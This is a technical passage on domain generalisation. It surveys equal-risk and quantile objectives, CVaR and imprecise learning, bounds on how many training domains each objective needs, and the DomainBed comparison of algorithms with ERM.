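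Eastwood and colleagues prove that this predictor is the causal one for linear models with squared loss, provided that the causal predictor's risk is the same in every domain and that the domains vary enough to rule out every other candidate. It suffices to have an intervention on each input that is an effect of the label, and enough ordinary variation in the other inputs to tell them apart. The earlier results of Peters and colleagues and of Krueger and colleagues required interventions on every input.

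The toxin model shows how much depends on what varies. Let $u$ be the variance of the exposure $X_1$, $v$ the variance of the noise in the disease $Y$, and $s$ the variance of the noise in the blood marker $X_2$:

| What differs between hospitals | Predictor with the lowest equal risk |
|---|---|
| $s$, with or without $u$ | Exposure only (causal) |
| $v$, with or without $u$ | Marker only |
| $u$ alone | A mixture of both |
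| $v$ and $s$ independently | None exists |

The paper's analysis of the third row is wrong. It states that the causal predictor is best when $v$ is smaller than $s$ and the marker is best when $v$ is larger. But with weight $b$ on the marker and $1-b$ on the exposure, the risk in every hospital is $v(1-b)^2+sb^2$, which is lowest at $b=v/(v+s)$. For $v=2$ and $s=1$, this puts two thirds of the weight on the marker and gives a risk of 0.67, compared with 2 for the exposure alone. This does not contradict the theorem, because no hospital in this case intervenes on the marker, so the theorem's last condition is not met.

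IRM looks for a stable relation instead of a stable risk, so it can still find the cause when $v$ varies. Eastwood and colleagues conclude that methods like IRM suit someone who wants to know the causes, while methods like EQRM suit someone who wants steady performance.

When $\alpha$ is close enough to 1 to force this behaviour, it no longer has much to do with the fraction of domains in which a predictor succeeds. For Colored MNIST, which has two training domains, the researchers tried values of $\alpha$ from $1-e^{-100}$ to $1-e^{-1000}$, which multiply the standard deviation by roughly 14 to 45. No one can estimate a failure rate of $e^{-100}$ from two domains, so $\alpha$ acts here as a penalty strength, much like $\beta$ in V-REx. The researchers chose among the values using test-domain data, as is usual on this dataset.

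### The iWildCam experiment

The camera traps are a better test of the quantile itself, with 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. Eastwood and colleagues report the following risks over the test cameras, where the number after EQRM is the $\alpha$ used in training:

| Method | Mean | Maximum | 0.99-quantile | 0.9-quantile | 0.75-quantile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 5.25 | 4.99 | 2.73 | 2.25 | 0.76 |
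| Group DRO | 1.73 | 5.54 | 5.29 | 3.36 | 2.18 | 1.65 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 4.98 | 4.50 | 2.66 | 2.12 | 0.73 |
| EQRM, 0.25 | 2.03 | 5.26 | 5.03 | 3.48 | 3.01 | 2.70 |
| EQRM, 0.5 | 1.11 | 4.11 | 4.04 | 2.15 | 1.71 | 0.68 |
| EQRM, 0.75 | 1.05 | 5.45 | 4.88 | 2.35 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| EQRM, 0.9 | **0.98** | 4.48 | 4.11 | **1.81** | **1.26** | **0.63** |
| EQRM, 0.99 | 0.99 | **3.55** | **3.44** | 2.00 | 1.30 | 0.64 |

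The figures are losses rather than error rates, so they can exceed 1. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, a model that gave all 182 classes equal probability would score 5.20 at every camera. ERM and Group DRO do slightly worse than that at their worst cameras, so they are confidently wrong there. Some of EQRM's advantage could therefore come from making less confident predictions rather than from identifying more animals correctly.

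The paper reports that EQRM tends to minimise the quantile it was trained for. This holds at 0.9 and 0.99, where the matching version has the lowest risk. The version trained at 0.9 also has the lowest median and 0.75-quantile, so training at a high level helped throughout the distribution. The version trained at 0.25 has a 0.25-quantile of 0.46, worse than ERM's 0.42, even though this is the quantile it was trained to minimise. Its risks at most other cameras are also much higher.

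EQRM's lower mean is surprising, since ERM is the method that minimises an average. ERM did have the lowest mean on the molecular dataset, the experiment's other dataset with many test domains. Eastwood and colleagues suggest two reasons for the iWildCam result. The 48 test cameras may differ from the training cameras by chance, or they may come from a different distribution, because test domains in WILDS tend to be harder.

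The second reason doesn't fit iWildCam well, because Koh and colleagues divided its cameras at random. The result could still be due to chance, and the table has no error bars. But an unlucky draw of a few hard cameras would mostly affect the upper quantiles, and EQRM at 0.9 also has a lower median and a lower 0.25-quantile than ERM (0.28 against 0.42 for the latter quantile). ERM is ahead only at the easiest camera.

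The training procedure suggests other explanations. ERM averages over photographs, so cameras with many photographs dominate, whereas EQRM computes one risk per camera. At a moderate quantile level, EQRM's objective is closer than pooled ERM's to a mean over cameras. EQRM training also started from the finished ERM model, with a learning rate chosen from seven values. Two controls would help to separate these effects from that of the quantile: domain-balanced ERM, and further ERM training from the same starting point with the same choice of learning rates.

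The batches also matter, because each EQRM step used 32 photographs from eight cameras and so estimated a quantile from eight risks, each an average over about four photographs. At $\alpha=0.99$ the kernel estimate from eight risks lies at least about one standard deviation above the largest of them. Much of the spread between these averages is due to chance, so the algorithm penalised difficult photographs as well as difficult cameras. Its objective was only loosely related to the 0.99-quantile over 243 cameras.

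Neither of the paper's two reasons addresses Group DRO, which did worse than ERM even on the maximum, which it is meant to minimise. The difference of 0.29 comes from one camera per method and is weak evidence by itself. Group DRO's median, more than twice ERM's, is stronger evidence. A likely cause is that Group DRO gives most weight to the training cameras with the highest loss, and some cameras have so few photographs, or such poor ones, that a high loss on them is a poor guide to new cameras. The lowest maximum in the table, 3.55, came from EQRM at 0.99, which does not minimise the maximum.

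The gains are smaller on DomainBed. Over five of its datasets, EQRM averaged 64.1% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for ERM and 64.6% for CORAL. Its largest gain over ERM was 1.7 points on Terra Incognita, where ERM's standard error was 1.8, and on DomainNet the two differed by 0.1 points. These datasets leave only three or five domains for training, and the score is a mean, so the comparison can test whether EQRM is a useful penalty on unequal risks but not whether it controls a quantile.

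### Averaging the tail

A quantile ignores how bad the excluded domains are. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), also known as the superquantile, averages the risks in the worst $1-\alpha$ of domains instead. At level 0 it is the mean over all domains, and as the level approaches 1 it becomes the maximum. In the ten-domain example:

| Predictor | Quantile, 0.5 | CVaR, 0.5 | Quantile, 0.8 | CVaR, 0.8 | Quantile, 0.9 | CVaR, 0.9 |
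|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **7** | 14.2 | **8** | 24 | 9 | 39 |
| B | 18 | 18 | 18 | **18** | 18 | **18** |
| C | 8 | **12.4** | **8** | 19 | **8** | 30 |

At level 0.8, CVaR averages the two worst domains, which gives $(39+9)/2=24$ for A and $(30+8)/2=19$ for C. CVaR is lowest for A at levels below about 0.07, for C from there to 0.78, and for B above that. It is thus more cautious than a quantile at the same level, so anyone comparing results has to know whether "0.9" in a paper refers to CVaR or a quantile. If C's worst error rose from 30 to 90, its CVaR at level 0.9 would also rise to 90.

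CVaR also has a second form, which Eastwood and colleagues use to connect it with distributionally robust optimisation. For $N$ equally likely domains,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(f)=\max_{w}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_iR_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i=1,\;\; 0\le w_i\le\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}$$

This is Group DRO with a limit on the weight of each domain. At $\alpha=0$ the limit forces equal weights, as in domain-balanced ERM. With ten domains and $\alpha=0.8$, no domain can have more than half of the weight. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.9, the limit is 1, so the objective over the training domains equals Group DRO's.

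Because the weights are never negative, CVaR keeps a convex problem convex, which a quantile need not do. It shares Group DRO's main limitation, which is that it gives a model no reason to ignore the fallen log if the log reduces the loss at every training camera. At a high quantile level, smoothed EQRM can favour a model that ignores the log if the log helps by different amounts at different cameras. CVaR is also more sensitive than a quantile to a hospital with blurry slides, because that hospital's high risk always enters the average, while a quantile can leave it out.

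### Independent domains and the 100 hospitals

Eastwood and colleagues propose training on 100 randomly chosen US hospitals, which would make the assumption of independent domains much more plausible. Random selection also resolves their worry about shared funders and suppliers, because a random sample from a fixed list represents the list however similar its members are.

The resemblance matters after deployment because if one supplier changes the software in its scanners, many hospitals shift together, and the share with high risk can jump well above $1-\alpha$. Failures also persist. At $\alpha=0.9$, up to 100 in every 1,000 hospitals may exceed the guaranteed risk level, and they will be the same hospitals every day until something changes. A developer who can briefly test the system at each new site could find many of them, which would make a quantile guarantee far more useful.

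In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) object to assuming a meta-distribution. They cite the statistician Peter Walley's argument that a probability distribution over probability distributions must reduce to a single distribution if it is used to make decisions. Assuming a meta-distribution would then amount to assuming that training and test examples come from the same distribution, which domain generalisation is meant to avoid.

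The argument applies to the average-case objective, which is an ordinary risk under the mixture of all domains, but it is weaker against a quantile. A predictor with an error of 25% in every hospital has the same risk under the mixture as one with errors of 0% in half the hospitals and 50% in the other half, but their 0.9-quantiles are 25% and 50%. A user who prefers one to the other is using information about domains that the mixture does not contain. The practical part of the objection still holds. If nobody knows where a system will be used, more data from the existing hospitals will not settle which distribution to assume.

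### Leaving the choice to the user

The engineers who train a medical system are rarely the doctors who use it. To choose between minimising the mean, a quantile or the maximum of the risk across domains, an engineer must guess how cautious the doctors want to be, and doctors may differ. Singh and colleagues therefore train one predictor with an extra input, a CVaR level that the user sets at deployment. Level 0 corresponds to minimising the average risk over the training domains, and level 1 to minimising the worst-case risk. They considered letting users weight each domain instead, but thought the weights would be hard to interpret and feared that users might favour the easy domains.

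Training has to serve every level at once. At each step, the algorithm *imprecise risk optimisation* chooses a new distribution over levels, the one whose average gradient is shortest. Averaging the objectives over a uniform distribution would be simple, but Singh and colleagues regard that choice as a commitment like any other. Suppose the gradients for two levels are $(3,0)$ and $(-1,1)$. Their plain average is $(1,0.5)$. Its dot product with the second gradient is −0.5, so a small step against it raises the second objective. The shortest weighted average puts a weight of 0.29 on the first gradient and 0.71 on the second, which gives $(0.18,0.71)$. Its dot product with both gradients is 0.53, so a small enough step against it lowers both objectives. Training stops when no direction improves every level.

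The paper also bounds how far the result can be from the best predictor for the user's level. The bound shrinks with more examples per domain and more sampled levels. It is weaker support than it seems because it assumes a linear rule for combining risks, and CVaR is not linear, since the domains that count depend on which have the highest risk. The bound also covers only risks in the training domains, not new ones.

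The experiments measure *maximum regret*, which here is the largest gap at any level between a predictor's CVaR and that of a model trained for that level. In the first experiment, the slope relating input to label was near 1 in about half of the 250 training domains and near −1 in the rest. Imprecise learning had a maximum regret of 0.87, compared with 6.18 for a model trained for the average case and 2.01 for one trained for the worst case. The fairer comparison is with a model that also takes the level as an input but trains on uniformly drawn levels. In a second experiment on the same kind of data, that model had a maximum regret of 0.94 and imprecise learning had 0.56, although Singh and colleagues note that the uniform version did better at the most cautious levels.

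Their real-data test predicts hourly bicycle rentals from the weather. The four seasons of one year are the training domains and those of the next year the test domains:

| Training method | Maximum regret |
|---|---|
| Average case | 4.81 |
| Worst case | 0.66 |
| Uniformly drawn levels | 0.72 |
| Imprecise learning | **0.42** |

At high levels, imprecise learning even beat the models trained specifically for those levels. Singh and colleagues explain that CVaR at a high level discards the data from easy domains, while a predictor trained for all levels together can still learn from them. This is a reason to train across levels even when the user's preference is known. But four test seasons from one city are weak evidence, and the worst-case model did almost as well.

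On Colored MNIST, the method scores well with a low level when colour predicts the label as it does in most training domains, and with a high level when that relation is reversed. Choosing the level this way assumes that the user knows which kind of domain they are in. A doctor may know that her hospital resembles those in the training data, in which case a low level is sensible. If she does not know, she faces the same choice as the engineer. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that users may struggle to say how risk-averse they are, and that training for a continuum of objectives takes more computation than training for one.

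## How many training domains each objective needs

A developer with slides from a few hospitals faces two kinds of sampling error. Each hospital supplies a limited number of slides, so the developer can only roughly estimate a predictor's risk there. These few hospitals may also represent other hospitals poorly. More slides from the same hospitals reduce only the first error. Below, $N$ is the number of training domains and $m$ is the number of labelled examples from each. Unless stated otherwise, the domains are independent draws from the meta-distribution.

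### The mean over domains

Li and colleagues bound the mean risk of every predictor in a class $\mathcal{F}$ at once. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and change smoothly enough with the prediction, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$ over the training data,

$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}[R^e(f)]\;\le\;\hat R(f)+2C_{mN}+2C_N+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mN}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $\hat R(f)$ is the average training loss, with equally many examples from each domain. $C_k$ is the *Rademacher complexity* of the class on $k$ examples, which measures how well its losses can match random plus and minus signs. More flexible classes match them better, so they have higher complexity.

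The two square roots do not depend on the class. At 95% confidence they add up to:

| Examples per domain | 4 domains | 40 domains | 400 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.44 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 2.24 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Unlimited | 2.22 | 0.70 | 0.22 |

Four hospitals with 10,000 slides each and 400 hospitals with 100 each both supply 40,000 slides, but the sum is 2.24 for the four hospitals and 0.24 for the 400. Since no loss exceeds 1, the bound is useless with four domains, even with unlimited data from each. Most DomainBed datasets leave only three training domains.

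The term $C_N$ treats each domain as a single example. If a network can produce any combination of 0 and 1 losses on four images, then $C_4=\tfrac12$, which adds another 1 to the bound.

Bounds like this are pessimistic because they cover every predictor in the class and every possible meta-distribution. If a single predictor, chosen in advance, has a risk with a standard deviation of 0.05 across domains, its average risk over four domains has a standard error of only 0.025. But the error still shrinks with the square root of the number of domains, so reducing it tenfold, to 0.0025, takes 400 domains, and no amount of data from the original four can replace the additional ones.

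*Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows that such guarantees need only one example from each domain. If the learner keeps one example from each of $N$ domains and discards the rest, the remaining $N$ examples are independent draws from the mixture of all domains, so any standard guarantee for $N$ examples applies to the mean risk. The paper's subtitle describes this as "probably approximately correct" domain generalisation, but "probably" refers to the draw of the training data. The error is averaged over domains, so the guarantee is average-case.

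Garg and colleagues found it unsatisfying that extra examples per domain made no difference, so they defined a *dataset-efficient* learner, which needs more examples per domain but no more domains to meet a stricter error target. No learner can achieve this in general. If each domain contains a single repeated input, extra examples from that domain add no information, whereas if all the domains are identical, one domain is enough.

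Extra examples can still make learning computationally easier. In one model, each hospital mislabels its own fixed fraction of slides. The learner trains a classifier at each hospital, uses it to correct the label of one held-out slide, and then learns from the corrected slides, one per hospital. The extra slides remove the label noise, but the number of hospitals still has to grow as the target error falls.

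### From the mean to most domains

A low mean says something about most domains if the risk does not vary much. Li and colleagues make this precise with Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's. If a predictor's risk has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the meta-distribution, then in at least a fraction $\alpha$ of domains

$$R^e(f)\;\le\;\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}$$

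With a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the bound is $0.20+3\times0.05=0.35$ for 90% of domains and about 0.70 for 99%. If the risks followed a normal distribution, the figures would be 0.26 and 0.32. The bounds are higher because they assume nothing about the shape of the distribution, and some domains can have a risk as high as 0.70. For example, a predictor with a risk of 0.195 in 99% of domains and 0.70 in the other 1% has this mean and standard deviation.

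The same predictor shows why the bound needs many training domains in practice. A sample of four domains has a 96% chance of including none of the bad 1%. In that case the training risks are all 0.195, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula wrongly gives 0.195 for any fraction of domains. With 400 domains, the chance of including no bad ones falls to 2%. Li and colleagues warn that a small variance over the training domains need not mean a small variance over the population.

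They also give a version that uses a bound on the mean and needs no separate estimate of the variance. Without further information, a mean of 0.20 guarantees little. A predictor that is always wrong in one domain in five and perfect in the rest has this mean, so no limit below 1 can hold for 90% of domains. They infer from this version that a strategy that works well on average should also work in the worst case. The inference holds for their two bounds, which rise together, but not for the risks themselves. In the ten-domain example, predictor A has the lowest mean risk and the highest maximum risk.

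### Estimating the quantile

Eastwood and colleagues avoid the detour through the mean. Let $\hat q_\alpha(f)$ be the estimated $\alpha$-quantile of a predictor's risk. In simplified form, their theorem is that with high probability, for every predictor in the class,

$$\big|\,q_{\alpha-\epsilon_2}(f)-\hat q_\alpha(f)\,\big|\;\le\;\epsilon_1$$

The error $\epsilon_1$ shrinks to zero as the number of examples per domain grows, and $\epsilon_2$ as the number of domains grows. Too few examples make the risk level inaccurate, while too few domains make the fraction of domains inaccurate. Suppose that $\epsilon_1=0.02$, $\epsilon_2=0.05$ and the estimated 0.9-quantile is 0.30. The guarantee is then a risk of at most 0.32 in 85% of domains. (The detailed theorem in the appendix proves only this upper limit, which is the half a cautious user needs.)

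The rate at which $\epsilon_2$ shrinks is easiest to see for one predictor, chosen in advance, whose risk in each training domain is known exactly. The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the gap between the observed and true fractions of domains below any risk level. With 95% probability, the gap for $N$ domains is at most $\sqrt{\ln 40/(2N)}$, which is 0.68 for four domains, 0.09 for iWildCam's 243 training cameras and 0.07 for 400 domains. A 0.9-quantile measured on 243 cameras could therefore be anywhere from the population's 0.81-quantile to its 0.99-quantile.

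A guarantee that holds for every predictor at once requires more domains. Kernel smoothing makes this guarantee possible by limiting the shapes that the estimated risk distributions can have, but it also introduces a bias. If the true risk distributions have bounded densities, $\epsilon_2$ shrinks roughly as the cube root of $\log N/N$. Increasing the number of domains from four to 400 then reduces $\epsilon_2$ less than threefold, compared with tenfold for the error in the mean. For smoother risk distributions, the rate can approach a square root.

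### The domain shattering dimension

The number of domains needed grows more slowly as the requirement tightens if the user fixes an acceptable error $t$ in advance and some available predictor meets it everywhere. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate predictors and picks one whose error is at most $t$ at all $N$ training hospitals. A candidate that exceeds $t$ at more than 10% of all hospitals has less than a $0.9^N$ chance of passing this test. The probability that any such candidate passes is below $1{,}000\times0.9^N$, which falls to 5% at 94 hospitals. If the developer tolerates failure at only 1% of hospitals, reaching the same 5% bound takes 986 hospitals. Tolerating a tenth as many failures takes about ten times as many domains, while estimating a fraction ten times as accurately takes 100 times as many.

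Most classes contain infinitely many predictors, so the developer cannot count them. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* replaces the count with the *domain shattering dimension*. A class *shatters* a set $S$ of domains at threshold $t$ with margin $\rho$ if, for every subset $E$ of $S$, some predictor in the class has error below $t-\rho$ in every domain in $E$ and above $t$ in every other domain in $S$. The dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

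For example, take a threshold of 30% and a margin of 10 points. Four predictors with these percentage errors shatter two hospitals:

| Predictor | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| J | 12 | 15 |
| K | 12 | 40 |
| L | 35 | 15 |
| M | 35 | 40 |

An error below 20% at one of these hospitals gives no information about whether the predictor will succeed at the other. The dimension is therefore the largest number of domains that can be independent of one another in this sense.

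The dimension stays low when domains are similar. Suppose every hospital uses one of five scanner models, and each predictor's error at any hospital is within 5 points of its error at a reference hospital with the same scanner. The class cannot shatter two hospitals with the same scanner, so the dimension is at most five, however many hospitals there are. If every predictor's error is below the threshold at every hospital, the dimension is zero and the choice of predictor does not matter.

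Let $G$ be the dimension. The algorithm in the paper picks the predictor with the lowest maximum error over the training domains, which is the objective of Group DRO. If some predictor stays far enough below $t$ in every domain, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the fraction of new domains where the chosen predictor's error exceeds $t$ is at most of the order

$$\frac{G\log^2 N+\log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

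A worst-case objective over the training domains gives a probabilistic guarantee over new ones. With five scanner models and 95% confidence, and ignoring constants and the $\log^2 N$ factor, limiting failure to at most 10% of domains takes about 80 training domains, and limiting it to at most 1% takes about 800. The number grows without limit as the tolerated fraction approaches zero.

No algorithm can do much better. The paper proves a lower bound that matches this bound up to the $\log^2 N$ factor, although it uses a slightly stricter threshold and adds a few domains to the family.

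To estimate all errors to within $\epsilon$, the learner needs on the order of $(d+\log(N/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ examples from every domain. Here $d$ is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs that its predictors can label in every possible way. Even for a simple class with $d=50$, setting $\epsilon=0.05$ requires more than 20,000 examples per domain, whereas the median iWildCam camera supplied 194 photographs. The guarantee therefore gives little reason to expect Group DRO to do well on iWildCam.

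The VC dimension $d$ also limits the number of domains needed, because $G$ is at most of the order of $d\log(1/\rho)$. Any class that can learn in a single domain can therefore learn across domains in this sense, though perhaps only with very many of them. The logarithm is necessary. For example, classifiers that compare a single measurement with a cut-off have a VC dimension of 1, but in the paper's construction they shatter four domains at a margin of one percentage point and seven at a tenth of a point. $G$ is generally hard to compute, so the theory shows what the required number of domains depends on but does not give that number for a particular network and population of hospitals.

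### Strict and relaxed benchmarks

*Rural Readiness* gives a guarantee that does not assume domains are random. It compares the learner with the worst of the predictors that perform well enough on the training domains. The *strict benchmark* requires these predictors to meet the error threshold in every training domain, while the *relaxed benchmark* lets them miss it in a fraction $\gamma$ of the domains.

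Let $t$ be the threshold, and let $a$ (the paper's $\alpha$) be a lower error that at least one predictor achieves in every training domain. For the hardest classes of VC dimension $d$, and up to logarithmic factors, the total number of labelled examples over all training domains is

$$\text{strict: }\;\frac{t}{(t-a)^2}\,N\Big(d+\log\frac1\delta\Big)\qquad\qquad\text{relaxed: }\;\frac{t}{(t-a)^2}\,\frac1\gamma\Big(d+\log\frac1\delta\Big)$$

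The relaxed formula applies when $\gamma$ is between $1/N$ and $1/4$. The number of domains has dropped out of it. With $t=0.10$, $a=0.05$, $d=50$ and 95% confidence, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the totals are:

| Training domains | Strict | Relaxed, $\gamma=0.01$ | Relaxed, $\gamma=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 106,000 | 106,000 | 21,200 |
| 100 | 212,000 | 212,000 | 21,200 |
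| 1,000 | 2,120,000 | 212,000 | 21,200 |
| 10,000 | 21,200,000 | 212,000 | 21,200 |

Requiring success on 99% of domains instead of 100% greatly reduces the number of training domains needed only when there are well over 100 domains in total. With 50 domains it changes nothing, because 1% of 50 is less than one domain, so no failure is allowed.

The strict benchmark requires a lot of data because a predictor may fail at just one training hospital. In the paper's hard case, every predictor but one fails this way, and the learner can rule each of them out only with enough slides from the hospital where it fails. The learner must therefore sample every hospital thoroughly. Under the relaxed benchmark, it has to exclude only predictors that fail at more than a fraction $\gamma$ of hospitals, and it can detect those by sampling hospitals at random. One algorithm repeatedly picks a hospital at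 random, draws a small batch of its slides and gives a mark to every predictor whose error on the batch exceeds $(a+t)/2$. It returns the predictor with the fewest marks.

Doing well at only the $N$ known hospitals takes far fewer examples. The paper cites results in which the number needed for this task grows with $N+d$ rather than $N\times d$. One method is to take a majority vote among predictors that each fail at a different known hospital. But in the hard case, each of these predictors, and therefore the vote, does no better than chance at the new hospital, while the one predictor that fails at none of the known hospitals is perfect there.

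The relaxed benchmark reduces the number of labelled examples but not the number of domains. When domains do come from a meta-distribution, the paper proves that with high probability every relaxed survivor exceeds a slightly higher threshold in at most a fraction

$$\gamma+C\big(\sqrt{\gamma A}+A\big),\qquad A=\frac{G\log^2(2N)+\log(2/\delta)}{N}$$

of new domains, where $C$ is a constant and $G$ is again the domain shattering dimension. To make $A$ small, $N$ must still be much larger than $G$. Even with unlimited domains, the first $\gamma$ remains. A developer who wants failures in about 1% of new hospitals must set $\gamma$ near 1% and still recruit at least of the order of $100\,G$ hospitals. If recruiting a hospital costs more than labelling its slides, the saving matters less than the table suggests.

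A small labelled sample from the new hospital does not help in the hardest cases either. The number of examples needed from the training domains stays about the same until the new hospital supplies enough labels to train a predictor from scratch, which takes on the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ labels for an excess error of $\epsilon$. This is compatible with the earlier example, in which a hospital chose between a steady and an uneven predictor after labelling a hundred slides, because choosing between two predictors takes fewer labels than choosing from a rich class.

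### Invariant predictors

Methods that look for invariance need enough training domains, because a spurious feature can look invariant across too few of them, even with unlimited data from each. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* shows that in a linear model, IRM needs more training domains than there are spurious dimensions.

An example with two blood markers shows why. At hospital 1, sick patients average 2 on the first marker and 1 on the second. At hospital 2, they average 1 and 3. Healthy patients average the same values with a minus sign, half the patients are sick, and the noise in each marker is independent with variance 1 everywhere. A score that weights the first marker by 0.4 and the second by 0.2 averages 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones at both hospitals. Its relation to the disease is therefore identical at both, so it satisfies IRM's invariance constraint.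 At a new hospital where sick patients average −1 on both markers, their score averages −0.6, so a high score now indicates health instead of disease.

If that hospital had been in the training data, no useful weighting of the two markers would have looked the same at all three hospitals. Each training hospital adds an equation that the weights must satisfy, and each marker adds an unknown, so a misleading solution generally exists unless there are more hospitals than markers. In a photograph, the spurious dimensions could include anything in the background, and three training domains can rule out very few of them.

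Methods that equalise risks in linear causal models can need fewer domains, because Eastwood and colleagues' theorem requires interventions only on effects of the label. If the label has ten causes and two effects, three domains can be enough, provided one is ordinary and each of the other two shifts a different effect or holds it at a fixed non-zero value. If each of the 12 inputs needed its own domain, the total would be 13.

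The number of training domains needed also depends on the kind of intervention. In the toxin model, suppose the variances are 1 for the exposure $X_1$, 2 for the noise in the disease and 1 for the noise in the marker $X_2$. One hospital records the marker normally, and another doubles every value. The predictor $\tfrac37X_1+\tfrac37X_2$ has a risk of 0.86 at both hospitals, while the causal predictor has a risk of 2, so a method that looks for the lowest equal risk selects the first predictor. At a third hospital that triples the values, that predictor's risk rises to 2.33. Two different rescalings are therefore needed to identify the causal predictor, whereas one shift would have been enough.

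## Controlled comparisons of algorithms with empirical risk minimisation

Most of the standard image benchmarks leave three domains for training, far fewer than the guarantees above require. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect a specialised algorithm to beat ERM on them. But one could still do so without a guarantee, so we need experiments to find out.

Before 2020, published experiments were hard to compare. Papers used different networks, datasets and data augmentation. Some did not say how they had chosen their hyperparameters, so readers could not rule out that they had used test data to do so. An algorithm could also appear to beat ERM only because its inventors had tuned it more carefully.

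### The DomainBed experiment

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reran the algorithms from scratch under the same conditions. The first version of their paper, from July 2020, compares ERM with Group DRO, IRM, Mixup, MLDG, CORAL, MMD, DANN and class-conditional DANN on all seven DomainBed datasets. The algorithms train a small network on the two MNIST datasets and fine-tune a ResNet-50 on the other five. The ResNet-50 is a 50-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Training on those five datasets also uses random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey.

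For each algorithm and each held-out domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random hyperparameter settings and trained a network with each. They split every domain 80/20, using the larger part for training and final evaluation and the smaller part to choose among the 20 networks. They repeated the entire study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and splits, so their error bars include the randomness of the hyperparameter search. In total, they trained 45,900 networks, or 5,100 per algorithm.

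DomainBed's ERM takes the same number of images from each training domain at every step, as Gupta and Sethi (2026) describe in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*. It therefore minimises the average loss with every domain weighted equally, rather than the average over all the pooled images.

### Three rules for model selection

Someone who has trained 20 networks must pick one without knowing how any of them performs in the new domain. DomainBed includes three rules for doing so:

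- *Training-domain validation* pools the 20% held back from every training domain and picks the network with the highest accuracy on it. The rule assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.
- *Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* trains one network per training domain, each time leaving that domain out and measuring accuracy on it. It picks the hyperparameters with the highest mean accuracy over the left-out domains and retrains on all of them. The rule assumes a meta-distribution and an average-case objective.
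- *Test-domain validation* picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. They limited it to 20 queries, one per hyperparameter setting, and used only the final checkpoint of each training run.

They argue that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem and, like fitting the network, needs assumptions about the new domain. They consider an algorithm incomplete without a selection rule and think its inventors should supply one.

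The table gives mean accuracy over the seven datasets under each rule:

| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | **67.2** | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | **64.7** | **69.4** |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| Class-conditional DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
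| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

The best algorithm leads ERM by 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 points respectively. Group DRO trails ERM by 1.5 points under training-domain validation, and more than two thirds of that deficit comes from DomainNet, where it scores 33.7 and ERM scores 41.2. The standard errors there are only 0.2, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. However, Group DRO aims for a low maximum risk, which these averages do not measure.

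Colored MNIST has a large effect on the averages. Under training-domain validation, all nine algorithms score between 51.5 and 52.0 on it. Under test-domain validation, IRM scores 70.2 and ERM 58.5. Colour predicts the label better than digit shape does in the dataset's best-known training domains, so validation on those domains rules out settings that ignore colour. IRM's penalty works here, but finding the right strength requires labels from the test domain.

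Without Colored MNIST, several of the differences in the table shrink or change sign. Under test-domain validation, IRM leads ERM by an average of 0.3 points across all seven datasets but trails it by 1.8 across the six that remain. MMD's lead over ERM under leave-one-domain-out validation becomes a deficit of 0.3 points. Leave-one-domain-out validation looks much worse than training-domain validation mainly because it lowers ERM's accuracy on Colored MNIST from 52.0 to 34.2. On the other six datasets, ERM averages 69.5 with training-domain validation and 68.7 with leave-one-domain-out.

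### What the first version claimed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that their ERM outperformed all previously published results on the datasets they compared. For example, it scored 85.7 on PACS against a previous best of 84.5, and 67.5 on Office-Home against 65.5. Under equal conditions, no algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point. They also concluded that the choice of selection rule mattered, and the oracle's advantage of about two points suggested room for improvement.

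They suspected that ERM's strength came from a larger network than earlier papers had used, strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, for Rotated MNIST, more training data. All of these are also available to competing methods. They wrote that their result did not refute earlier work and that some of these methods might overtake ERM with the same techniques. They claimed only that a substantial improvement over ERM on these datasets had proved hard to get, not that the eight algorithms could never beat it. They did not present training-domain validation as the right way to choose hyperparameters. They also questioned the datasets, since the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to label a few.

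The published version of the study has 14 algorithms and slightly different figures. *SelfReg* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2021) reproduces its results for training-domain validation, where CORAL averages 67.5, ERM 66.6 and Group DRO 64.8. Four of the 13 alternatives score higher than ERM, all by less than a point. V-REx, one of the algorithms added in the published version, scores 65.6. Neural versions of marginal transfer learning and adaptive risk minimisation score 66.2 and 66.1, so the extra information they draw from unlabelled inputs did not raise their averages above ERM's.

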